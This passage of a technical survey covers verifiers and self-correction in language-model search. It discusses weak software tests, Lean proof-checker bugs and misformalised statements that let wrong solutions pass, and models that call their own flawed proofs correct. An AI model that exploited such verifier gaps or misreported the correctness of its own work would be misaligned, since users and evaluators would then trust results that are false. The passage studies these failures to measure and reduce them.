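Better tests reduce f directly. If extra tests catch 90% of the wrong programs that used to pass, the ceiling in the one-in-10,000 example rises from 9% to 50%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. Their system first writes tests for relevant code that the existing tests never run. It then has a language model invent plausible but wrong fixes that pass all the tests so far, and writes further tests to catch them. The 30 leading systems had submitted 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one issue, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes that left out the conversion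 passed.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Proof* that the problem persists with a much newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the original tests on 85.0% of the same 500 issues. An automated auditor then looked for inputs on which an accepted fix behaved differently from the official one. It found them for nearly a third of the accepted fixes, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. Some of the differences may concern behaviour that the issue didn't specify.

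Both projects had the official fix to compare against. An unsolved issue has no official fix yet, so the tests available during a real search will usually be weaker than these.

### Exact proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean removes the ceiling for the statement it checks. If f is zero, a/(a + b) is 1, and every accepted proof is correct. Rejecting correct proofs then makes the search longer but no less accurate. For example, if the checker runs out of time on half of them, the search needs twice as many draws.

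Wrong proofs can still pass because of faults outside Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command relies on the compiler being correct as well as the kernel, and a stray axiom in a problem file can let a prover assume what it was supposed to prove. Patched software and strict rules about axioms and commands prevent most of these errors. The Lean community has released a tool, comparator, that enforces such rules.

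The harder problem is a formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant. An early version of a problem in the CombiBench collection assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. Lean's definition always counts zero as a period, so the assumption was impossible and any conclusion followed from it. Lean also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 as 0, which can change what a formula means without anyone noticing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, though some are copies of the same fault in different versions of a benchmark. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that a model still gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem.

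Unlike a weak test, a faulty statement affects every attempt at a problem in the same way. Every accepted proof solves the problem if the statement is right, but perhaps none does if it is wrong. For hard problems, most of the accepted proofs can come from faulty statements. If a search could find a real proof for 1% of a set of open problems, and another 2% had a faulty statement with an easy proof, two thirds of the announced successes would be false.

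Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, an automatic theorem prover, on the collection, and report that inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations", meaning Lean statements that don't match the intended mathematics. They have corrected 291 such errors so far. Human reviewers check each new statement, and contributors add simple test theorems that should be provable if the definitions are right.

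This kind of review is practical because people need to check a statement only once, however many proofs a search tries. A statement written before the search is also harder to tailor to an easy proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the formal proof that confirmed it used a statement already in the collection.

For ordinary software, someone first has to write the formal statement, or specification. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification for each of the 500 GitHub issues and a program for checking proofs about code, and the model's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to about 95%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault was describing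 only part of the required behaviour, so a program could be proved to satisfy the specification and still not fix the issue.

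## Critique and revision: when feedback improves an answer

When a verifier rejects an answer, independent sampling discards it and starts again, even if only one line was wrong. Self-refinement instead tries to fix the rejected answer.

### One round of the loop

The best-known version is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes out its steps as formulas. A model M reads the prompt x and writes a draft, y₀. In round t, it first criticises the latest answer:

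critique_t = M(x, y_(t−1), instructions for criticising)

It then writes a new answer with the old one and the critique in view:

y_t = M(x, y_(t−1), critique_t, instructions for revising)

In self-refinement, the same model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, without extra training. It repeats the critique and revision for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop improving.

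In the earlier example, a program wrongly cut off decimals. To fix it, the loop has to detect the error, locate the line that causes it, and repair that line without breaking another. If these steps succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, each given that the previous one succeeded, a round fixes the program about 34% of the time. A critique can also find a fault that isn't there, and the revision may then spoil a correct program.

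The stopping rule determines which answer the user gets. A loop with a fixed number of rounds returns the last answer, even if an earlier one was better. If the loop instead stops when the critique contains no objections, the critique serves as a pass-or-fail verifier, so the loop can stop on a wrong answer.

### When more rounds help, stall or harm

A model with two states, right and wrong, captures most of this. Let r be the chance that a round repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. If the answer is right with probability A_t after t rounds, then

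A_(t+1) = (1 − s)·A_t + r·(1 − A_t)

The first term covers right answers that survive the round, and the second covers wrong answers that the round repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the two flows balance, which means r·(1 − A) = s·A. Solving for A gives the long-run accuracy:

A* = r / (r + s)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance from A* by 1 − r − s, so

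A_t = A* + (1 − r − s)^t · (A₀ − A*)

Unless r and s are both 0 or both 1, the last term dies away, and the quality of the first draft stops mattering. With r = 10% and s = 5%, the long-run accuracy is 67%:

| First draft | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 50.4% | 65.2% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 77.0% | 67.6% |

The same rates help a weak first draft and damage a strong one.

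For rare answers, the rate s at which revision spoils correct answers matters as much as the rate r at which it fixes wrong ones. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 tries, and each round of revision fixes a wrong proof ten times as often, so r = 1/1,000. If each round also spoils a correct proof 10% of the time, the long-run accuracy is only about 1%. To reach 50%, s would have to be no more than 1/1,000.

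Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, also analyse the case of a perfect verifier, which keeps the first right answer, so s is zero. The chance of success after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − r)^t·(1 − A₀). Independent tries follow the same formula with p in place of r, so whether revision beats fresh sampling for the same compute depends on how r compares with p. A later section makes this comparison.

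To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated r and s from a single round and predicted the accuracy of later rounds. Over five rounds, the predictions stayed close to the measured curves across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the loop still ended at the same accuracy. Their loop had no written critique, as the prompt just asked the question again.

*MarkovScale* (2026) calls the two states a "deliberate coarse-grained abstraction". A proof with one missing step and a hopeless proof count as the same state, although the first is much easier to repair. Problems also differ in how easily revision can fix their wrong answers. If the first round fixes half of the wrong answers in a dataset and later rounds can't fix the rest, r falls from 50% to zero after the first round, but the formula would still predict further gains.

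Repeated checking and revision can improve a model's answers to individual problems. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check and revise its answers for up to 80 rounds. They used problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones.

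The model had failed nine of the 60 problems even by majority vote, and the loop affected these differently. On a hexagon problem, accuracy rose from 18% to 80%. If that is the long-run level, a revision was four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On a divided-disk problem, accuracy rose from 7.5% to only 20%, which on the same assumption means a revision was four times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. A majority vote over 64 runs of the loop still got the disk problem right, because the wrong answers differed from one another.

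The success rate on two problems fell from 0.6% to zero or nearly zero. On another problem, about a pentagon, it rose from zero in 128 single tries to 25%. By the 3/n rule, no correct answers in 128 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, so the correct answer may not have been especially rare. Eighty rounds on that problem took about 10 million tokens.

### The dispute over self-correction

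Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved on single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. Later the same year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which the model gets no outside information, such as tests, tools or a hint about whether its answer is right. On reasoning problems, the models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after revising their answers.

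The two findings are easier to reconcile if we account for outside help. Some reported gains relied on access to the correct answers. A loop that uses them to decide when to stop never revises a right answer, so s is zero and accuracy cannot fall. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it work.

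Newer models did little better without guidance. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passed only if it met every item on its problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Over five unguided turns, pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%.

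Lee and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 moved between right and wrong answers, and the counts conflict with the assumption that r and s stay fixed. From the first turn to the second, the implied r was about 3% and the implied s about 6%. From the second to the third, they rose to about 14% and 43%. After the first turn, the model also wrote 70% fewer reasoning tokens and used them mostly to confirm what it had already written.

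The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), who argue in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They gave five models one chance to revise their answers. One benchmark was SAT, where a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check clause by clause. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

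The table shows four cases in which the first answers were right about 35% of the time. The last column gives the result of the two-state formula for the measured r and s.

| Model and task | First answer | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (s) | After one revision | r/(r + s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open questions | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% | 76% |
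| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |

Claude Haiku corrected nearly as large a share of its wrong answers as DeepSeek did, but it changed more than five times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy did not improve. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong, probably because a model that checks a correct assignment has little reason to change it. The long-run figures for the first two rows are probably too high, because the first round fixes the easiest mistakes.

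The average gain from revision tended to be larger on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). Language models rated how easy each subtask was to check, so this is suggestive at best. Stav and colleagues also found that revision hurt performance in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly using the critique to decide whether to keep its first clue, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

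These comparisons are between a single answer and an answer plus a revision, which uses at least twice as much compute. They show that revision can help, but not that it helps more than sampling a second answer would.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

Li (2026) tried to measure the three steps separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K word problems, and Li then tested each model on its own wrong solutions.

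| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Repaired in one try | Repaired with the model's own guess at the location | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It must often have solved the problem afresh without detecting the old mistake, so a model doesn't always need to detect an error to repair it. GPT-3.5 repaired only a third as many errors as it detected. Its detection rate is hard to interpret, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

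Li's main claim is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and the margin of error on that figure easily includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow. Li writes that hints about an error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from five to eight with such hints.

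Much of the gain over three rounds may come from trying again. With three independent attempts at its one-try rate, GPT-3.5 would have repaired about 61% of its errors at least once, and Claude 3 Haiku about 64%, close to the 68% and 61% that Li measured.

Models revise their answers much more successfully when they have better information about what is wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without saying which items its answer had failed, raised its pass rate after five turns from 31.3% to 75.8%. When the prompt listed the failed items, most of the large models passed more than 90% of problems by the fifth turn. When it listed only half of the failed items, models fixed those and mostly missed the others.

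Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can fix faults in an answer but can't identify them. The checklists may exaggerate this gap. Language models wrote many of them from the reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution as well as the location of the fault.

### The blind spot and the word "Wait"

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The *self-correction blind spot* is

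1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% and more than doubled average accuracy. The word adds no information about the problem and only shifts the distribution of the next tokens towards a correction. Tsui traces the effect to training data. In common datasets for teaching chatbots to follow instructions, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced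 the blind spot by 76%.

In these tests "Wait" always followed a planted error, so they measure repairs but not how often the word makes a model abandon a right answer. Planted errors are also easier to catch than a model's own, so the result doesn't mean that "Wait" fixes most mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not know how to recognise the rest.

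Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect from labels alone. They repeated a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, word for word, and labelled the copy as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 cases. The study measured explicit rejection rather than correct final answers, and models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. A loop designer can still apply the result easily by presenting the draft to the critic as somebody else's work.

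### A gold-medal loop without outside information

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop for solving International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which require full proofs. A model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it once. A separate prompt tells the same model to check the proof step by step, without correcting anything, and to write a bug report that distinguishes critical errors from gaps in the justification. An optional step removes false complaints from the report. The model then revises the proof, and the check repeats. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and abandons the attempt if serious faults persist.

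The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an earlier independent evaluation, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of 32 of its own solutions.

Huang and Yang's procedure got no information from a search engine, code or any other tool, so it counts as intrinsic self-correction and is a strong counterexample to the claim that such self-correction can't work on reasoning. The loop did give the model more room to reason, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of hidden reasoning per call, and its first attempt nearly always used them all, so each later call let it continue work it hadn't been able to finish. Huang and Yang also ran the procedure repeatedly until it succeeded and don't report the total compute, so the comparison with 32 samples doesn't control for compute.

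Requiring a proof to pass five checks filters out far more wrong proofs than right ones. If each check passes a wrong proof half the time and a right one 90% of the time, and the checks err independently, only 3% of wrong proofs pass all five, compared with 59% of right ones. Liu and colleagues show how this fails when the model is weak. If a wrong proof is at least as likely to pass all five checks as to be repaired by a revision, a loop that starts from a wrong proof ends on a right one at most half the time. If each check passes 80% of wrong proofs, revision would have to repair more than about 33% of them per round before the loop could end on a right proof more than half the time.

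Liu and colleagues also tried Huang and Yang's stopping rules with the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With these rules, the model solved only two of the nine hard AIME problems, compared with five when the final answer came from a majority vote regardless of the verdicts. The loop sometimes accepted a wrong solution, but more often it stopped after ten failed checks in a row.

### Training the critic

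In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their generator could improve a proof when a separate verifier pointed out faults, but tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the generator to identify such flaws itself.

DeepSeekMath-V2 used proofs that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1 to train a verifier, which lists the faults in a proof and predicts its grade. A verifier can predict the right grade and still invent the faults, so the paper also trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real. Rewarding the verifier for listing real faults raised the average quality of its reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. Finally, the paper trained the generator to write a proof and then assess it. About three quarters of the generator's reward depended on the proof and one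 quarter on the honesty and accuracy of the assessment, so admitting an error earned more reward than hiding it.

The refinement test used 32 separate threads on each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. Each thread revised its proof until the model gave the proof full marks or the thread reached its limit of eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored better still. However, the scores came from the team's own verifier, so a flawed proof could have counted as a success if its errors were ones that both the verifier and the generator tend to miss.

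Human experts graded the results of a larger search. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, or 4,096 assessments before any revision. In each round, the model revised the 64 best proofs using eight assessments of each, preferably ones that reported faults. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The search used no outside feedback while it ran, but the experts' earlier grades had shaped both the critiques and the revisions.

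### Feedback from a compiler

*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean. Before the first attempt, the system looks up relevant definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean compiler then checks the translation and reports errors such as unknown names or mismatched types. If the statement compiles, a language model checks whether it means the same as the original and describes any difference, such as a missing assumption. The system uses this feedback, and more library entries if needed, in its next attempt.

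Each statement went through at most three rounds. Of the roughly 367,000 translations that passed both checks, about 69% came from the first round, 20% from the second and 11% from the third.

The library entries and compiler messages give the model facts that it didn't have, or didn't use, when it wrote its first attempt. A compiler error shows that something is wrong and often where, so the model only has to fix it. The loop still relies on a language model to judge whether the translation keeps the original meaning, so it can accept one that compiles but states a different theorem.

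Pu and colleagues write that a single pass would not have produced the last 31%. This is true of the pass they ran, but fresh attempts at the failed statements would also have produced some of that 31%. The percentages don't give r for each round, because they exclude the statements that never passed.

### Where judging is easier than producing

A model can improve its own answers only if it judges them better than it writes them. This advantage is called the *generation-verification gap*, although Weaver's developers use that term for the correct answers that a selector fails to pick. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap exists for problems such as SAT, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. An aesthetic gap is the ability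 to recognise good writing without being able to produce it.

A fair measurement of how well a model judges answers has to subtract the accuracy a trivial judge would achieve. Guessing gives 50% accuracy when half of the answers are right. If only one in 10,000 of a model's own answers is right, a judge that calls every answer wrong is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the right ones.

Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. All of them learned to recognise the correct fact before they could produce it, though most closed this gap with more training. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

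GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. For poorly documented events, they could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With somewhat better coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with the best coverage they could do both. Self-criticism can therefore help with recall only in the middle range. It can also mislead there, because after training replaced an invented fact with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both answers as correct.

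On problems that take reasoning, a model can in theory be much better at ranking answers than at writing correct ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies reward models that score an answer by how much more probable it is under a trained model than under the original. The paper proves that such a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one even if training has raised its chance of writing a correct answer by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was one in 10,000 and the factor is 2, the model can rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 5,000 tries.

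Whether a real model has such a gap depends on the task and the model's ability. Shao and colleagues found no gap for proofs in ordinary language until they trained a verifier, because the models too often accepted invalid proofs.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, found that a model needs some initial ability to improve much by training on its own judgements. They used logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. The smallest Gemma model solved 7.8% of the puzzles before training and 8.4% afterwards. A larger one improved from 31.0% to 44.8% with the best of the methods, compared with 53.3% when it was trained with correct answers instead of its own judgements. A 12-billion-parameter model that also revised its answers reached 52.8%, almost the 53.6% it reached with correct answers.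 Qi and colleagues estimate that a model must already solve about 30% of these puzzles before its judgements contain more signal than noise.

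## Whether revision reaches answers that independent sampling misses

A fair test of revision compares it with independent sampling on the same problems and with the same budget. The test counts the problems for which each method produces a correct answer at any stage. The final choice of answer doesn't affect this count, so it measures only what each method can generate.

On a single problem, revision beats independent sampling when its repair rate r is above roughly c·p, where p is the chance that a fresh draw is correct and c is the compute a revision round uses relative to a draw. A round with a separate critique uses about twice as much compute as a draw, so for a proof with a p of 1/10,000, r has to be above about 1/5,000. It also has to stay that high over repeated rounds, with the earlier mistakes still in the prompt.

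### What earlier attempts can tell the model

Earlier attempts can help even if none of them is right, because they influence what kind of answer the model writes next. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* by treating a model's training data as a mixture of several "reference policies", each with its own probabilities for the answers to a prompt. One policy might produce terse solutions and another elaborate ones. Each training sequence contains several answers from the same policy, so the model learns to infer from earlier answers which policy to follow.

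Let q_i(y) be the probability that policy i gives to answer y, and let w_i be that policy's share of the training data. After a history h of earlier answers, an ideally trained model gives y the probability

P(y | h) = Σ over i of w_i(h) · q_i(y)

By Bayes' theorem, the weight w_i(h) is proportional to w_i times the probability that policy i would have produced all the answers in h. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so P(y | h) is a weighted average of the q_i(y). An average can't exceed its largest member, which gives the bound

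P(y | h) ≤ max over i of q_i(y)

No choice of earlier answers can make y more probable than the best single policy makes it. If that policy gives y a probability of q, any revision loop needs at least 1/q draws on average to produce y.

The gain can still be very large. Suppose a policy with a share of 0.001 gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, while every other policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The prior probability of the right answer is then 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 9,900, so independent sampling needs roughly 10,000 draws on average to find it. If the prompt made it clear which policy to follow, it would take about ten.

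A revision loop can reach a rare high-reward answer in stages. Suppose the good policy also writes promising but wrong answers half the time, and each of these is 100 times as likely under the good policy as under the others. Each promising answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds of the good policy by 100.

| Promising answers in the prompt | Weight of the good policy | Chance that the next draw is right |
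|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 10 |

At first, about one draw in 180 produces a promising answer. With that answer in the prompt, finding a second takes about 20 draws, and with both in the prompt, finding the right answer takes about 11. The whole search takes about 210 draws instead of 9,900.

In Yu and colleagues' method, *reward-filtered sequential best-of-n*, a reward model scores each new answer, which joins the prompt only if its score passes a threshold. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The theory assumes that every answer above the threshold is more likely under the best policy than under any other. If the reward model overrates the typical answers of a bad policy, those answers fill the prompt and make similar answers more likely.

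The theorem guarantees a smaller saving than the example shows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of draws is roughly the geometric mean of the number of blind draws needed to collect enough promising answers and the number needed to find the right answer directly. With the numbers above and a 5% shortfall, that is about 1,900 draws. The theorem gives no saving when promising answers are so rare that collecting enough of them takes more blind draws than finding the right answer.

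Yu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It beat both plain best-of-n and a loop that put recent answers in the prompt whatever their scores. On MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME problems, its lead held or grew as the budget increased. On three other benchmarks, the simpler methods gradually caught up, which suggests that the filter only found the same answers sooner. These tests scored only the returned answer, so they don't show whether a right answer was already among the independent draws.

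The bound also leaves out much of what people mean by revision, because each policy writes every answer from scratch. Earlier answers can show the model which policy to follow, but the model never continues from a correct lemma in one of them. If no policy does better than the model did on the four-step proof from the first section, every loop covered by the bound needs at least 10,000 draws on average, whereas a search that could check and keep each step needed only about forty short tries. Real revision can therefore beat the bound, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

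### Loops that stop exploring

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, ran the equal-budget test on 27 combinations of loop, model and benchmark. They used three loops:

- Self-Refine, with its alternating critiques and revisions
- reasoning cache, in which the model summarises its last answer on one page and solves the problem again with the summary in view
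- recursive self-aggregation, which shows the model several earlier answers at once

The models were GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The benchmarks contained 400 olympiad problems, 39 other hard mathematics problems and 100 puzzles based on games. Loops and independent sampling each had 60 attempts per problem, without tools or outside feedback.

Most of the loops soon stopped exploring. Rance and colleagues explain this with *attractors*, sets of answers that a loop rarely leaves. By their definition, a loop inside an attractor has less than a 10% chance of leaving in the next round, and a loop that comes near enough has more than a 90% chance of entering it within a fixed number of rounds. To find attractors, they had a small model summarise every answer, turned the summaries into vectors, grouped similar vectors and counted how often the loops moved between groups. As a check,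 they generated new next steps from answers inside attractors, and 92% to 100% of these stayed inside.

On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four states, where a state is whatever the loop carries from one round to the next. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% and was usually highest for recursive self-aggregation. After a run entered an attractor, its chance of solving the problem in later rounds dropped to almost zero, and a loop that gets stuck in its fourth round has used 60 attempts on about four ideas.

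Repeating the same answer during revision is fine if that answer is correct. On a problem about the diagonals of a 1001-sided polygon, one Self-Refine run began with the correct answer, 499,000, and kept it. Another run made a different error in each of its first three answers, then from the fourth answer on repeated a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

To estimate how often this does harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same problem in which both runs ended in attractors. In 15.4% of the pairs, exactly one of the two attractors contained only wrong answers. At least 7.7% of attractors were therefore wrong on problems that the same loop could solve. Since about 75% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the wrong ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

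### Switching models to escape

One model may reject a wrong argument that another keeps repeating. Rance and colleagues therefore sent each call in the loop to one of the three models at random. The share of runs in an attractor by the fourth state fell from 53.0% with GPT OSS 120B alone to 31.8% with the mix.

The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of the 60 attempts was right. The rows for loops are averages over the three kinds of loop.

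| Method | Olympiad problems | Other hard problems | Game puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, GPT OSS 120B | 82.8% | 64.5% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Independent draws, mixed models | 82.0% | 62.8% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Loops, GPT OSS 120B | 81.9% | 64.4% | 78.9% | 75.0% |
| Loops, mixed models | 85.9% | 66.6% | 79.3% | 77.3% |

The loops solved no more problems than independent draws when they used one model. The paper reports a gain of 3.3 points for loops that mixed three models, compared with independent draws from the same mixture. The gain is only 1.9 points over independent draws from GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of the three, though this comparison puts the mixture at a disadvantage because it used GPT OSS 120B for only a third of its calls. Recursive self-aggregation gained the most, solving 87.2% of the olympiad problems, compared with 82.8% for independent draws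 from GPT OSS 120B.

The weaker models don't seem to have supplied the missing answers themselves, because adding those models to independent sampling lowered the total. In one hand-picked number theory problem, GPT OSS 120B alone kept answering 17,424 and Gemma often answered 132. Both answers were wrong, and no model solved the problem alone, with or without a loop. With both solutions in its context, GPT OSS 120B identified the conflict and answered 263, which was also wrong, then reached the correct answer, 69,169, in the next round. Rewording the problem each round or raising the temperature had no such effect on the totals.

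This is good evidence that revision can reach answers that an equal number of independent draws miss, but not that it can reach very rare ones. By the 3/n rule, a problem that 60 draws fail to solve could still have a success rate of up to 5% per draw, so a few hundred more draws might also have solved many of the problems that only revision solved.

Simple mixing also made the loops abandon right answers, and final accuracy was no better than with GPT OSS 120B alone. Rance and colleagues partly fixed this by having recursive self-aggregation choose GPT OSS 120B for about 83% of calls at first, then raising that share steadily to 100%. This allowed exploration in the early rounds while preserving its results in the later ones. Final accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GPT OSS 120B alone on the olympiad problems and 2.3 points higher on the game puzzles.

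Mixing also helped a larger pair, Qwen3 235B and GPT OSS 120B, on the 39 hard problems, but the experiments didn't include frontier models. Attractors are less common on some tasks. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, only 8% to 26% of single-model runs entered one within four states.

### Combining several attempts

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the loop that gained most from mixing solutions. The loop starts with a population of N independent solutions. For each solution in the next population, the model receives K randomly chosen solutions from the current one and tries to write a better one. After T rounds, the loop returns a random solution from the last population. With N = K = 1, this is ordinary self-refinement.

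With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles. It also raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 43.9% to 73.2% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote over the same number of answers. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, Qwen scored 47.6% with the method and 35.0% with voting. Self-refinement scored 53.3% on AIME and 39.2% on HMMT, but it used far less compute because it refined only one solution for ten rounds.

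Most of this gain seems to come from spreading correct answers that the first population already contained. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked how often a population included at least one correct answer. That share stayed about level from round to round on the mathematics problems and fell by 6% to 8% on programming problems, while the accuracy of a randomly chosen member rose towards it.

Right solutions can spread quickly once the population contains a few. If two of 16 solutions are right, a random group of four includes at least one of them 45% of the time. If the model always recognised and kept a right solution that it saw, the next population would have about seven, and the one after that about 15. But if each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the first population contains a right solution only 0.16% of the time, so there is usually nothing to spread. The results with GPT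 OSS 120B alone are consistent with this. Recursive self-aggregation solved 75.2% of problems at some stage, compared with 75.4% for independent draws.

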